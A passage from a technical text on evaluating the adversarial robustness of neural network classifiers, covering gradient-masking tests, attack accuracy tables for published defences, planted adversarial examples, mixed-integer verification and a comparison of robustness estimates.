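A jagged function has the opposite effect on the estimate. An example is the margin 1 − 2x plus a zigzag that rises and falls between 0 and 0.01 with slopes of 10 and −10, which a ReLU network can compute over any bounded interval. The robust radius at x = 0 is still about 0.5, but the local slope is now either 8 or −12, so the linearised distance is 0.125 or 0.083. A gradient attack with steps shorter than one zigzag gets stuck at the first low point and finds no adversarial example. The estimate therefore makes the network look much too fragile, while the attack's failure suggests far more robustness than it has. Disagreement between the estimate and the attack is a useful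 warning, but their agreement is not reassuring if both depend on a flat gradient.

### Tests for gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues recommend two tests for gradient masking. One checks whether an attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does. The other removes the limit on the size of the perturbation, since an unrestricted attack should always succeed. Gomes applied both tests and also measured the cosine between the perturbations that FGSM and PGD find. A cosine near 1 means that the gradient at the original image already points in the direction PGD ends up taking.

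The table shows accuracy at 8/255 for several of the 25 models. The SPSA attack estimates gradients from the network's scores alone. Gradient clipping limits the size of the weight updates in ordinary training. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation are published defences.

| Model | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training at 16/255 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
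| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 0.12 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% | 0.48 |
| Most robust published defence | 68.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 61.5% | 0.75 |
| Ordinary ResNet-18, 100 epochs | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 |

Feature Scatter essentially passed both of the older tests. SPSA did at most half a point better than PGD, and PGD with no limit on perturbation size reduced accuracy to 0%. But AutoAttack fooled the network on many more images. Adversarial Interpolation kept an accuracy of 4% with no size limit, which is a warning sign. Doubling the perturbation size also barely helped PGD against either defence, which is another warning sign. It lowered Feature Scatter's accuracy by 6 points, compared with 28 for the most robust defence.

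The cosine distinguishes both defences from the other published ones, for which it was between 0.65 and 0.77. However, the ordinary ResNet-18 had a cosine as low as that of the network trained with FGSM at 16/255. A low cosine therefore indicates that the loss is far from linear, which is common in networks that nobody claims are robust. The measure also relies on PGD's perturbation being the correct one, although PGD can fail. Gomes found that the cosine between successive PGD perturbations worked about as well, and warns that both measures need a robust reference model for each architecture.

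Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation appeared to be the two most robust models under PGD. But their gradient norms, 0.021 and 0.022, were about twice those of the other published defences, which is consistent with their lower accuracy under AutoAttack. An estimate that takes little compute can therefore reveal an error in an attack when the estimate and the attack do not fail for the same reason.

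A more direct test is to plant adversarial examples and check whether the attack finds them. The tester replaces the network's final layer and trains the new one so that every test image has a nearby point in another class. A good attack should then succeed every time. For "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", the original attack succeeded on only 60% of the images, which showed that the attack's results were unreliable. The same construction could test an estimate that takes little compute, because the planted point gives a known upper bound on the radius.

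### Mixed-integer verification as a reference

On a small network, exact verification removes the uncertainty about the attack. The mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues describes each ReLU with linear constraints. Suppose bounds on the earlier layers guarantee that a unit's sum s stays between l and u within the ball, where l is negative and u is positive. The program gives the unit an output y and a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and requires

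y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ s − l·(1 − a)

With a = 0, these constraints force y to be 0. With a = 1, they force y to equal s.

For g at x = 0 with a ball of radius 1, the sum in the first unit lies between 9 and 11, so that unit is always on. The sum in the second lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so only that unit needs a variable. The solver then covers only two cases, which give the exact radius of 0.952.

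Solvers avoid trying every combination by first letting a take any value between 0 and 1. In the example, y can then be as large as 0.25(x + 1), so the lowest possible margin is 0.5 − 0.6x. This margin reaches zero at x = 0.833, which gives a valid certificate from one easy linear program. If such a certificate exceeds the distance to a known adversarial example, the solver can discard a whole group of cases. Without this shortcut, a solver might have to try up to 2¹²¹ (about 10³⁶) combinations for the 121 undecided units in the MNIST network of Tjeng and colleagues.

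The tools in the 2026 verification competition can handle much larger networks, but they only check whether robustness holds at a given ε. Computing exact radii for many images is still practical mainly for small networks or networks trained to be easy to verify.

Leaving out the images on which the solver times out would make the estimate look better than it is. These images tend to have many units that can switch nearby, and the linearised distance is least reliable on such images.

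For the images on which exact verification did not finish, a certificate and an attack still give an interval that must contain the radius. If the certificate is 0.3 and the attack succeeds at 0.5, an estimate of 2 is at least four times too large. This check also works on networks too large for exact verification, although the interval may be too wide to rule out many estimates.

### Assumptions, errors and uses

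Each measure in the table serves as an estimate of the robust radius. An overestimate makes the network look more robust than it is.

| Measure | What it assumes | Direction of error | Cost per image | Proper use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit Jacobian norm | Equal margins, and a network that is linear up to the decision boundary | Either way | A few backward passes | Sensitivity to very small perturbations |
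| Linearised distance | A network that is linear in every direction up to the decision boundary | Either way | One gradient per class | A first estimate, alongside an attack |
| Single-region certificate | Exact arithmetic | Never too large, usually far too small | Gradients of all hidden units | Quick proofs for very small perturbations |
| CLEVER | Random samples that reveal the steepest slope | Usually too small, sometimes too large | Up to 512,000 gradients per rival class | A rough estimate without a guarantee |
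| Certified slope bound | Exact arithmetic | Never too large, often far too small | Milliseconds to minutes on small networks | Proofs that extend beyond one region |
| Crossing count | Crossings that all change the slope by similar amounts | Gives no distance | One forward pass per sampled point | Finding where a path leaves a linear region |
| Local complexity, by counting units in a frame | Nearby unit boundaries that indicate fragility | Gives no distance | About 50 forward passes | Following one network during training |
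| PGD or AutoAttack | Nothing if it succeeds; a thorough search if it fails | Never too small | Tens to thousands of passes | Upper bounds on the radius |
| Exact verification | Exact arithmetic and enough time | None if it finishes | Seconds to hours, exponential at worst | Reference values for small networks |
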